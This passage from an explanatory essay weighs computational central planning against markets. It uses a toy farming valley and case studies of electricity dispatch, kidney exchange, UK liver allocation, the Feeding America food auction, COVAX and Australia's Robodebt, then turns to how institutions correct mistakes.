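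The factory-to-shop problem has more quantities than Shalizi's Soviet plan. His rule predicts that a problem with that many quantities would take about 1,550 years to solve, but the new solver took 32 minutes. The comparison overstates the solver's advantage, because Shalizi assumed a desktop computer and a much harder type of problem. Still, the result shows that a plan with 12 billion quantities would not necessarily take centuries to compute.

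The test problem is also much simpler than an economy. Deza and colleagues generated it artificially, with 34 goods moving from factories through warehouses to five shops. It has only 2 million constraints. A plan for 12 million products in a thousand places would need about 12 billion, one to balance each product in each place. Of the problems they solved, the one with the most constraints has 163 million.

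We can roughly estimate the equipment needed for Shalizi's plan. If each of the 12 billion quantities has 100 inputs, the table has 1.2 trillion non-zero entries, about 30 times as many as the largest problem ShardLP has solved. ShardLP, which used H200 GPUs for the star problem, needs 24 bytes for each entry. The table alone would therefore fill the memory of about 190 H200s, a small fraction of the GPUs in a large AI data centre.

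The number of rounds is much harder to predict. The factory-to-shop problem took 4,600 rounds, while the easy heat-source problem took 935,040, although it has only about 1/400 as many quantities. The hard version of the heat-source problem is the same size and remains unsolved. Applegate and colleagues warn that some linear programmes will probably always be too difficult for first-order methods. We won't know whether an economy's plan would be more like the factory-to-shop problem or the heat-source problems until somebody tries one with realistic data.

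### The cost of a cotton gin

All these problems are linear, so in them making twice as much of something takes exactly twice the inputs. Many real activities don't scale this way because they have fixed costs. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and fuel even if the plane is nearly empty.

Suppose the valley can sell cotton only if it has a gin, a machine that separates the fibre from the seeds. A gin costs 15 however much cotton it processes. The mixed plan now scores 165 instead of 180, still more than the 160 for growing only grain. If the gin cost 25, the mixed plan would score 155, and the valley should grow only grain. The planner has to solve the problem once with the gin and once without it. With 50 independent choices of this kind, there are more than a million billion combinations.

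Solvers avoid checking most of the combinations. For each group of combinations, they first allow fractions of a gin, which makes the problem linear again and gives a score that no real plan in the group can beat. If that score is lower than the score of a plan they have already found, they can discard the whole group. Faster linear solvers therefore help here too, but there is no guarantee that they can discard enough combinations.

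Several of the eleven test problems are simplified in this way. The shipping plans may use a fraction of a ship, and the solution to the star problem gives a lower limit on the length of a tour but not an actual tour.

Fixed costs cause trouble for markets as well. When the gin costs 15, the best plan includes it, but at the shadow prices of 0.5 and 1.5 cotton earns only enough to pay for its water and land, so a gin owner with many rivals would lose the 15. A single cotton company could do better by growing slightly less than 20 units, so that some water stayed unsold and its price fell to zero. Land would then cost 2, and cotton would earn a profit of 1 a unit, enough to cover the gin. The market can therefore get close to the best plan, but only if one company has power over prices.

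### Rain and tomorrow's plan

Planners also have to decide before they know what will happen. Suppose the valley will have either 150 or 90 units of water, with equal probability, and the farmers must plant first. The old plan of 60 grain and 20 cotton suits the average of 120. It scores 180 in a wet year and 150 in a dry year, when half the cotton fails, for an average of 165. Planting 75 grain and 5 cotton scores 165 in both kinds of year. The plans tie under the objective function, so the planners must also judge how bad a poor harvest would be.

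A plan for several years has to specify what to do after each possible sequence of events. If each year can be wet or dry, there are 1,024 possible sequences over ten years. If ten conditions can each take one of two values every year, there are more than a billion sequences over three years. Planners can't list them all, so they have to plan for a sample, which may not include the sequence that happens.

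Boboc objects that even a completed plan would describe only one moment, since new products appear every day. As Hayek's followers argue, finding out what a new product is worth is harder than computing a new plan. Once planners know the product's worth and the inputs it needs, they can test it against the shadow prices, as the farmer did with flax. A solver can also start from yesterday's plan and prices instead of from nothing.

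But frequent replanning can be disruptive, because a small change in the data can change the plan a lot. The valley's best plan drops grain altogether once cotton's weight passes 6, so the plan would keep reversing if the estimate of that weight moved between 5.9 and 6.1. Farmers can't replant every week, and a country can't abandon half-built factories each time an estimate changes. The planners would have to include the losses from switching in the model, which makes each period's plan depend on the one before and the problem larger.

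### Markets have a hard problem too

Boboc says markets allocate resources better and faster, but Cockshott describes a market as "a rather slow computer", because prices change only as firms produce more or less, which can take months or years. By then people want different things, so the calculation never finishes.

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reviews what computer scientists know about how hard such problems are. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists often predict that people will reach one, but there is probably no algorithm that can always find one in a reasonable time. Traders are unlikely to reach an equilibrium that a computer can't find.

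Prices can also fail when people want goods only in combination. An airline may want a take-off slot in one city only if it can get the matching landing slot in another. In the worst case, reaching the best allocation through prices requires a separate price for every possible bundle, and 30 slots make more than a billion bundles. Ordinary prices work well when goods are valuable separately.

These are worst cases, and Hamilton and colleagues point out that typical cases may be much easier, especially if a good approximation is enough. The same caution applies to planning. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can get close to an equilibrium with computation that grows only as the square of the problem's size. But the prices they reach depend on who trades with whom first. Comparing this rough result with a planner's exact optimum would repeat the mistake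 Demsetz complained about, this time in favour of markets.

### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in the same computer simulation. Each simulated world has 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 per cent and uses a table of inputs to set production. In the markets, firms respond to prices over ten rounds, and one market has extra help smoothing prices and covering shortages. A scoring program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights.

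The planner had an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the assisted market and 0.31 for the ordinary one (lower is better). It came first in all 15 worlds and under all 25 sets of weights. A search for shocks that would make it score worse than the assisted market found none, though the search ran for only 18 steps for each type of world.

Fernández Salguero warns that these results do not establish that planning is better, and lists design faults that explain much of the planner's advantage. The program assigns firms to industries at random, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 industries have no firm. No firm can enter them, however high the price rises, whereas the planner sets production for every industry.

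The planner also has the table of inputs, each industry's capacity and some information about local conditions, while market firms do not use the table. Only the planner has a special rule for supplying essential goods. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero, so it can't lose points for them. Four of the five types of world in the final test had already appeared in earlier tests.

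Another fault is that the scoring program overstates the output available to meet final demand. In the steel example, about 5 of the 105 tonnes go back into the coal mines, but the program would count all 105.

The simulation also leaves out most of what makes a real plan hard to compute. Nobody invents a product, and the planner never has to revise its plan. Fernández Salguero recommends a new version in which planners and firms have the same production technology, firms can enter empty industries, and both sides can search for new products. He also wants an independent team to design some of the test worlds.

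## Allocation systems that already run on optimisation

Algorithms and formal rules already allocate electricity, donated organs, charity food and vaccines. None of these systems governs a whole economy, but they have run for years and researchers have measured the results, so they are better evidence than a simulated contest.

### Dispatching power stations

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. In much of the United States, a grid operator runs an optimisation program about every five minutes to decide how much each power station should produce. Stations submit bids stating how much they can generate and at what price. The program combines these bids with the operator's demand forecast and the limits of the network. *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025) describes the objective as buying energy at the lowest cost within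 the grid's engineering limits.

Suppose a rural power station can produce 200 megawatts and bids $20 a megawatt-hour, while a station in a city bids $50. The countryside needs 30 megawatts and the city needs 150. If the line between them could carry 150 megawatts, the rural station would supply all 180 megawatts for $3,600 an hour.

The line has two identical circuits, each able to carry 100 megawatts. Together they could carry the city's 150, but if one failed, the full load would overload the other. The operator therefore limits the flow to 100 megawatts. The rural station produces 130, the city station produces the other 50, and the cost rises to $5,100. *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2017) analyses a two-station model of this kind and calls the largest possible ratio between the two costs the price of security.

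The same calculation sets a price for each place, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. The price is $20 in the countryside and $50 in the city, because the line is full and only the city station can meet extra demand there. The line's shadow price is the difference, $30. *Large Fluctuations in Locational Marginal Prices* (2020) notes that the price is the same everywhere when no line is full.

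Customers pay $8,100 an hour in total and the two stations receive $5,100. The remaining $3,000 is the 100 megawatts on the line multiplied by the $30 price difference. Operators usually pass this money to companies that hold rights to the line's revenue. A large, lasting price difference shows investors where a new line or power station would be worth building.

At these prices neither station would gain by changing its output if both bid honestly. But the operator needs 50 megawatts from the city station, so the station's owner could bid $500 instead of $50. *A Nash Equilibrium Need Not Exist in the Locational Marginal Pricing Mechanism* (2013) shows that when stations bid strategically, there may be no stable set of bids. American operators therefore often replace a station's bid with an estimate of its costs when the station faces too little local competition. They can do this because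 a gas-fired station's costs depend mostly on the price of gas and the efficiency of its turbines, which are much easier to check than a farmer's knowledge of a field.

Grid operators propose changes to the rules, and in most of the United States a federal regulator has to approve them. Texas has its own regulator, which overruled the pricing software in February 2021. A winter storm had disabled many power stations, and the operator cut off millions of customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The software treated the disconnected customers as a fall in demand, so prices dropped as low as about $1,200 a megawatt-hour during a severe shortage. The regulator ordered the operator to set the price at the maximum, $9,000.

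The best measurement of the benefits comes from a 2022 study by the economist Steve Cicala, which compared American regions that adopted this kind of market between 1999 and 2012 with regions that had not yet done so. Before the change, local utilities mainly ran their own stations to meet their own customers' demand. Cicala found that the markets lowered the cost of generation by about 5 per cent. Utilities had already used optimisation within their own areas, so the gain came partly from trading across a wider region, not from the algorithm alone.

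### Swapping kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a relative willing to give them a kidney but with the wrong blood group or tissue type. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1991 and the use of optimisation to 2004.

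Suppose there are three pairs, A, B and C. Donor A could give to patient B, donor B to patient A or patient C, and donor C to patient A. There are two possible exchanges. A and B can swap, which gives two transplants, or A can give to B, B to C and C to A, which gives three. Both exchanges use donors A and B, so at most one of them can go ahead. With *x* for the two-way swap and *y* for the three-way exchange, the problem reads:

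- maximise 2*x* + 3*y*
- with *x* + *y* no more than 1
- and *x* and *y* each either 0 or 1

The answer is *y* = 1, and all three patients receive a kidney. This is an integer programme: the choices have to be whole numbers because half an exchange would help no one.

With more pairs, arranging swaps as they come up can miss possible transplants. Suppose pair A can swap with B or C, and B can also swap with D. If doctors arrange the swap between A and B first, C and D are left without a swap. If they look at all four pairs together, they can match A with C and B with D. Exchange programmes therefore collect pairs and periodically calculate which swaps to make.

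They also limit the length of an exchange. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a cycle at once, because a donor whose relative has already received a kidney might back out, and nobody could force them to go ahead. A three-way exchange therefore needs six operating theatres. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) considers only cycles of up to three pairs, since longer ones can often be split into shorter ones. Even with this limit, no known algorithm always solves the problem quickly. Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 realistic problems.

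A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a chain by giving a kidney to the patient in one pair, whose own donor gives to the next pair, and so on. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016) points out that if one donation in a chain falls through, all the later ones do too, so several shorter chains work better in practice than one very long chain.

The goal of "as many transplants as possible" therefore needs some refinement. In 2012, David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley described the British programme as first maximising the number of exchanges that contained a workable two-way swap, and only then the total number of transplants. In the example, A and B could still swap if patient C became too ill for surgery. This rule could mean planning fewer transplants, but it was meant to reduce the number lost at the last minute. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that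 runs the programme, sets the rules with advice from clinicians.

American hospitals now carry out more than 1,000 kidney transplants a year through exchanges, roughly a sixth of their kidney transplants from living donors. Most of these patients would otherwise have stayed on dialysis or waited for a kidney from a deceased donor.

In 2019 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that American hospitals arranged most kidney exchanges themselves instead of sending their patient-donor pairs to a national programme. A hospital bears the cost of taking part in a national programme, while many of the benefits go to other hospitals' patients. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that solving this problem could increase the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. A better matching algorithm would add few of these transplants, because it has no data on the pairs that hospitals don't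 send.

### Who gets the next liver

Before March 2018, a donated liver in the UK was usually offered first to the transplant centre responsible for the donor's hospital, and its doctors chose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant then introduced a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* summarises several goals that the scheme's designers had compared in simulations. Allocating by need favours the patients likely to die soonest without a transplant, allocating by utility favours those likely to live longest after one, and allocating by benefit favours those whose predicted survival would increase most. In the simulations, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life.

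According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the algorithm uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how many of the next five years the patient would survive with the donor's liver and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The liver goes to the patient with the highest score in the country, provided that patient's doctors think it suitable.

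A few groups of patients bypass the score. Patients who would die very soon without a transplant come first. The scheme also sets aside a tenth of the remaining livers, chosen at random, for patients with unusual conditions that a survival prediction would miss. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups, quotes one such patient, whose itching was so severe that they could hardly sleep.

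### Why younger patients scored badly

The choice of five years turned out to matter a great deal. Researchers in Edinburgh calculated scores for patients of different ages whose livers were equally diseased. These were the typical predictions, in days out of a possible 1,826:

| Age | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

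The scores are medians, so they differ slightly from the gap between the other two columns. The older patients scored higher because both groups were likely to survive most of the five years after a transplant, but the model predicted that the older patients would die sooner without one. The score did not count survival beyond five years. Suppose the older patient would live 12 years with a new liver and the younger patient 30. Over a lifetime, the transplant would add about 11 years for the older patient and 28 for the younger, which would reverse the ranking.

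PSC Support explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. This was a reasonable start, but it left most of the benefit to young patients out of the objective. The Edinburgh researchers also doubted the predictions of survival without a transplant, because of biases in the waiting-list data. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while still too healthy to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become very ill first. The modelling supports the claim that it was much harder for patients under 45 to score high enough for priority. It does not support the stronger claim, made by a consultant quoted in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, that none of them could, however ill they were.

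The scheme's defenders have evidence too. After its introduction, death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across age groups. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the list fell, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after surgery did not get worse.

Later results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. At least one year was therefore worse than any in the earlier period. The pandemic also disrupted transplants, which makes the comparison harder.

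Doctors keep a good deal of control. They can decline an offer, and one patient was offered 34 livers. Transplant centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. A centre can use these livers to help a young patient with a low score.

A committee of liver specialists writes the allocation policy, and a group within NHS Blood and Transplant approves it. Officials have changed the score several times. They adjusted it after discovering an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer, and re-estimated its weights in October 2022. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and Harrison criticised some of the score's results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet. Two months later, officials stopped factoring in whether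 a patient was in hospital.

None of these changes extended the five-year limit. A formal review began in 2025, and the patient groups asked for more years of life to be counted, for quality of life to be included and for the weights to be explained publicly. In late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working on changes arising from the review.

### Food banks that bid with artificial money

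Feeding America, a charity, passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States. In 2005 it replaced central assignment with an auction, and this switch provides the closest available before-and-after comparison of the two methods. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the auction, describes both systems in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017).

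Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue. Feeding America measured each one's need, mostly by the number of poor people in its area, and offered the next truckload to the food bank that had received the least relative to its need. The food bank had four to six hours to accept. If it refused, it moved down the queue as if it had taken the food.

The queue almost perfectly met its goal of giving every client an equal weight of food. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more pounds. But the formula counted a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of pasta. It also ignored what food banks already had, because about three-quarters of their food came from other donors and Feeding America had no record of it. The redesign committee repeatedly discussed the Idaho food bank, which had a warehouse full of potatoes when Feeding America offered it more.

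Many food bank directors disliked the idea of a market. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors mainly feared that food banks with wealthy donors would outbid the rest. The committee therefore invented a currency called shares, which food banks could spend only on food in the auction. Feeding America hands out shares in proportion to need.

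Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday, and the highest bidder wins the truckload and pays its bid in shares. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, as in a Vickrey auction, but the others thought paying what you bid would be easier to understand. At midnight the shares spent that day go back to all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000, a food bank with 2 per cent of the total need would receive 200.

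To protect small food banks, the committee let them borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a truckload. Food banks can also sell food they do not need and make negative bids, receiving shares for taking a load nobody wants. The members voted for the new system by a large majority. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reported that the auction was still running twice a day.

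### Who took which food

The auction prices showed how wrong it was to treat all pounds of food as equal. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Food banks value produce, but local donors already gave them so much that they would bid little for more.

Food banks with good local supplies tended to buy small amounts of expensive food, and the others bought cheap food in bulk. Prendergast calls the two groups "food rich" and "food poor". Compared with the old system, the food-poor group received 66 per cent more of the cheaper food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food. It could get more of both because the food-rich group left some of its shares unspent, which lowered prices. Prendergast could not see what the food banks had in their warehouses, so he sorted them by what they bought, and the labels are only a guide to which ones were short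 of food.

A later analysis, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), found that small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Nobody appealed to the committee that Feeding America set up to hear complaints of unfairness. Arnold became one of the auction's most enthusiastic users.

Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds a year, from a base of 200 to 220 million before the change. Half of that increase came within seven months, which suggests that the auction helped. But an early draft, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015), warns that the increase has many possible causes, and no comparable charity kept the old system to serve as a control. The clearest effect of the auction is the about 12 million pounds a year that food banks put up for sale from their own stocks.

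### How much the auction was worth

Nobody can directly observe what a truckload of food is worth to a food bank, so estimates of the total gain depend on a model. In the published paper, Prendergast estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. In an earlier version (Prendergast, 2016), also called *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, he put the gain at almost 100 per cent of the food that passed through the system.

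In *Choice by Design*, Altmann separately estimated the auction's value from bids placed between 2014 and 2017. He simulated the old queue with the same food banks and found that switching to the auction was worth as much as 32.7 per cent more food. About 88 per cent of food banks were better off under the auction. Altmann did not help design it, so his result is useful support, though the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

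He attributed 48 per cent of the gain to letting food banks see many loads at once, and another 36 per cent to letting them show by their bids how badly they wanted a load. Under the queue, Feeding America offered one truckload at a time, and food banks accepted food they did not much need because they could not tell when the next offer would come.

The old queue was a weak example of central assignment, since a central planner could also allocate many loads together. Prendergast considered a better central rule, which would send large food banks less food but of higher quality. He found that even this rule would perform far worse than the auction, given the information Feeding America had. This is strong evidence that participants' choices can reflect knowledge that a central planner lacks, as Hayek argued.

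The Feeding America result is weaker evidence for ordinary markets. Feeding America still decides centrally how much each food bank can spend, which prevents rich food banks from outbidding poor ones. Prendergast does not regard the result as a victory for markets, and he points out that the setting was unusually favourable. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day and the same food banks keep bidding for years, so a food bank that finds nothing useful today can save its shares for tomorrow.

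### Sharing vaccines between countries

COVAX was an international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines and sharing them among countries. Gavi, an organisation that funds vaccines for poorer countries, negotiated with the manufacturers. The World Health Organization (WHO) led a separate process that decided where the doses went. COVAX's objective, as stated in Gavi's *COVAX pillar structure and principles*, was to make vaccines quickly available and affordable to every country, whatever its income.

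Its allocation rule was simpler than the other systems' algorithms. According to *How will the Vaccine Allocation work in practice?*, countries received doses in proportion to population in the first phase, until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people. The planners thought this would cover health workers, older people and others at high risk. A second phase would give more weight to how badly the disease threatened each country.

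Suppose COVAX has 9 million doses for three countries with 60, 20 and 10 million people. They receive 6, 2 and 1 million doses, enough to give two doses to 5 per cent of each population. The shares are the same even if the smallest country has by far the worst outbreak, or if the largest has already bought vaccines elsewhere for half its people.

Such a plain rule made sense in 2020 because nobody could predict where the next wave would hit, and governments could check the arithmetic themselves. It became less suitable as countries made their own deals with manufacturers. In 2021 Gavi proposed taking account of all the vaccines a country had, from any source, and how many doses it could use. In the example, the two smaller countries would then share the 9 million doses, enough to cover 15 per cent of their people.

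### Too little vaccine to allocate

COVAX's main difficulty was getting vaccines. It aimed to have more than 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. *COVAX* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2021) describes the first allocation, which assigned 237 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine for delivery by the end of May. By early June, COVAX had shipped only about 80 million doses of all vaccines combined.

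One reason was that richer governments had bought first. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that by November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, before regulators had approved any of the vaccines. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's population. COVAX's rules allowed its members to make these separate deals.

COVAX also depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports so it could vaccinate its own people. COVAX received almost nothing more from the institute until November.

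COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so it had reached only about half its target by the deadline. By then it had allocated almost 1.7 billion doses, but many had not arrived. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that if every country had reached 20 per cent coverage by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries.

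Poor countries still probably did much better under COVAX than they would have by competing for vaccines alone. By October 2022 it had delivered more than 1.8 billion doses to 146 economies, over 90 per cent of them to people in lower-income countries. By then, 51 per cent of people in the 92 poorer economies it subsidised had received a full first course, compared with 63 per cent worldwide. But many of those doses came too late for the worst waves of 2021, and a more sophisticated allocation rule could not have delivered them sooner.

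### What the successful systems had in common

The table compares the systems on five conditions that might explain their results. An outside authority here means a body above the participants that can correct the system and make them comply.

| System | Narrow goal | Measurable inputs | Comparable goods | Outside authority | Control over supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity dispatch | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
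| Kidney exchange (US) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Weak | Partly |
| UK liver scheme | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Food bank queue | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Food bank auction | Yes | Through bids | Through prices | Yes | Yes |
| COVAX | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |

Every system had a narrow goal, so that cannot explain the differences. The narrow goal made the calculation possible but also caused some of the worst problems. The food bank queue gave out equal pounds of food per client, but it sent potatoes to Idaho, which already grows plenty of them. The liver score maximised survival over five years, so it undervalued patients who could live for decades.

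The food banks provide the best evidence on measurable inputs and comparable goods, because the method of allocation changed while the charity, its members and its measure of need stayed much the same. An electricity operator can compare bids directly because a megawatt-hour delivered to a particular town is the same whichever station produced it. Feeding America could not compare cereal with potatoes in the same way until food banks began to bid for them.

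An outside authority matters most when the model is wrong. The Texas regulator could overrule a price within hours, and British officials could change the liver score for every hospital at once. But the speed of correction varied widely, and the liver scheme kept its five-year limit for more than seven years.

COVAX lacked both authority over its members and control over supply, so we cannot tell from its record alone which mattered more. American kidney exchange helps a little to separate the two. Its algorithms work well on the patient-donor pairs they receive, and the main loss comes from pairs that hospitals withhold. In both cases, missing supply did more harm than any fault in the calculation.

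These are only a few cases, and systems that failed early are less likely to have left good records. Still, COVAX is the only one that had to allocate a resource among sovereign states. Rich governments could have given it control over supply in 2020 by agreeing to buy vaccines only through COVAX, but each would have had to give up its place at the front of the queue with no assurance that the others would do the same.

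## Finding and correcting mistakes

Correcting a mistake takes up to four steps. People have to notice it, trace it to its cause, fix it, and remove those in charge if they refuse to change anything. Feeding America's offers of potatoes to Idaho, for example, came from a formula that treated all pounds of food alike, and Feeding America fixed the mistake with its auction. The food banks never needed to remove anyone, because Feeding America was willing to change.

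In a market, a bakery whose bread too few people want loses money. If the losses continue, it closes, and other firms take over its oven and customers. About half of new American businesses close within five years. Nobody has to work out what the bakery did wrong, because customers can go to a rival that didn't make the same mistake. But this only corrects mistakes that lose the firm money, so the cotton farmers stayed in business while their chemicals killed the fish in the next valley.

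Democracies depend on people to complain about mistakes, journalists to report the complaints, and courts and opposition parties to take them up. Voters can then dismiss the government. But each voter has only one vote with which to judge everything a government has done, so the government may lose few votes over a mistake that harms a small or unpopular group.

Correction can be much faster with an optimisation model. Suppose the farming valley has 105 units of water instead of the 120 in the model. Gauges would reveal the shortage within a season, a program could trace it by comparing forecasts with measurements, and a new plan could follow the same day. But the same monitoring would not detect damage to the lake and its fish, because the data would show only that the valley grew 60 grain and 20 cotton and scored 180, as predicted. Figures can look just as reassuring when people have learned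 to game them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

| Step | Bankruptcy and competition | Elections and a free press | A model's own monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Quickly, if the firm bears the loss | When people complain and others listen | Quickly, if the data include the harm |
| Trace | Often unnecessary | Through inquiries and courts, often slowly | Quickly for wrong data, poorly for a wrong goal |
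| Put right | Customers and investors move to rivals | New laws, court rulings and compensation | One change can apply everywhere |
| Remove | Owners lose their money | Voters dismiss ministers, but rarely officials | Needs someone outside the model |

### Removing bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper based his defence of democracy on the last of these steps. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complained that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. Any ruler may be incompetent or cruel, so Popper asked instead how to design institutions that stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. He distinguished democracies from other systems by whether people could remove their government without bloodshed.

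Elections then don't have to select the wisest rulers or reveal what everyone wants. Majority cycles are also less of a problem, because voters can dismiss a government without agreeing on how to rank every possible plan.

Popper also opposed redesigning a whole society at once. If a planner changes a thousand things together, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A plan on that scale takes years and inconveniences many people, so the planners get used to ignoring complaints, including reasonable ones.

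A central optimiser may be hard to replace, because whoever chooses its objective may strongly want to stay in power, and anyone trying to remove them would depend on their system for wages, fuel and electricity. An advocate of central optimisation could reply that a model has no wish to stay in power and is easier to replace than a dictator, but this applies to models that only give advice.

### Taking small steps

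The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related argument about ordinary policy in his essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Textbooks told officials to list their goals, compare every possible policy and choose the best, which is roughly what an optimiser does. Lindblom observed that in practice officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and he thought they were right to. The effects of a small change are easier to predict because they resemble the effects of earlier changes. If the prediction is wrong, officials can soon reverse the change.

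Suppose the valley grows only grain, and the model recommends 60 grain and 20 cotton. The farmers could switch at once or add 5 units of cotton a year. If the model is right, farmers who switch gradually take four years to reach the best plan and give up harvests worth 30 along the way. If the model leaves out the lake, the fishers will start losing fish after the first 5 units of cotton, when the damage is 7.5 a year instead of the 30 a year that all 20 units would cause.

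Correcting mistakes through small steps works only if the damage shows up early and someone can undo it. A lake may look healthy until chemicals reach a certain level and then lose all its fish. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small steps suit a society whose present policies are fairly good and whose problems change slowly. Climate change meets neither condition. Some decisions also can't be split into small steps, as with the cotton gin.

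### Famine and the free press

The Indian economist Amartya Sen has made the strongest claim about correction in democracies. Since the early 1980s, he has argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a reasonably free press. The government learns from newspapers that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. Preventing a famine is usually affordable, because famines rarely affect more than a tenth of the population. During a severe drought in 1973, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed about 5 million people on public works so that they could buy food.

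Sen contrasts India with China. Between 1958 and 1961, a famine caused largely by the Chinese government's farm policies killed roughly 30 million people. Local officials had reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, so the leaders believed the country had far more grain than it did. No newspaper could contradict them, and the main policies continued for three years. India's last famine of comparable severity killed 2 to 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule.

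Some cases challenge Amartya Sen's claim that major famines do not happen in functioning democracies. Olivier Rubin, a Danish political scientist, argued in 2009 that people had starved under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can say that these were food crises rather than major famines, or that the democracies were not functioning properly. But if they say this about every counterexample, the claim becomes true by definition. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when a famine in the south killed perhaps a quarter of a million people. Civil war had kept much of the south from voting, so the government had little to fear from the people who were starving.

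Sen also accepts that democracies do much less about ordinary hunger, which is rarely news. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years outnumbered those in China's famine. So elections and newspapers seem to work best against a sudden, visible disaster that affects people whom other voters care about. They can work badly in other cases, as they did in Australia and the Netherlands.

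### Australia's Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the government approved an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover money from people it had supposedly overpaid. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, and the person did not explain the difference, the system usually raised a debt.

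Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the other half. Her average over the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having earned that much in every fortnight she was out of work, and demand some of her benefits back.

In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. A Royal Commission later found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials used to check about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. The notices left out the responsible division's phone number to make people reply online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, and anyone who did not respond could end up with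 a debt.

Many people noticed the mistake. By January 2017 the press had reported many cases of wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. His April 2017 report concluded that the system complied with the law, and ministers cited the report to answer their critics. Tribunal members cancelled some debts because an average did not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but ignored the reasoning, which was easier because nobody published the decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but officials never had the draft finalised.

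Two people forced the change by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Their cases led the government to consult its most senior legal adviser, who said that averages alone could not establish a debt. Ministers stopped relying on them in November 2019, three years after the full launch and five years after the first legal warning. The government had won a general election in May 2019 with the scheme still running.

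*Accountability and justice* estimates that the robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026, and that payments to people who chose an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028.

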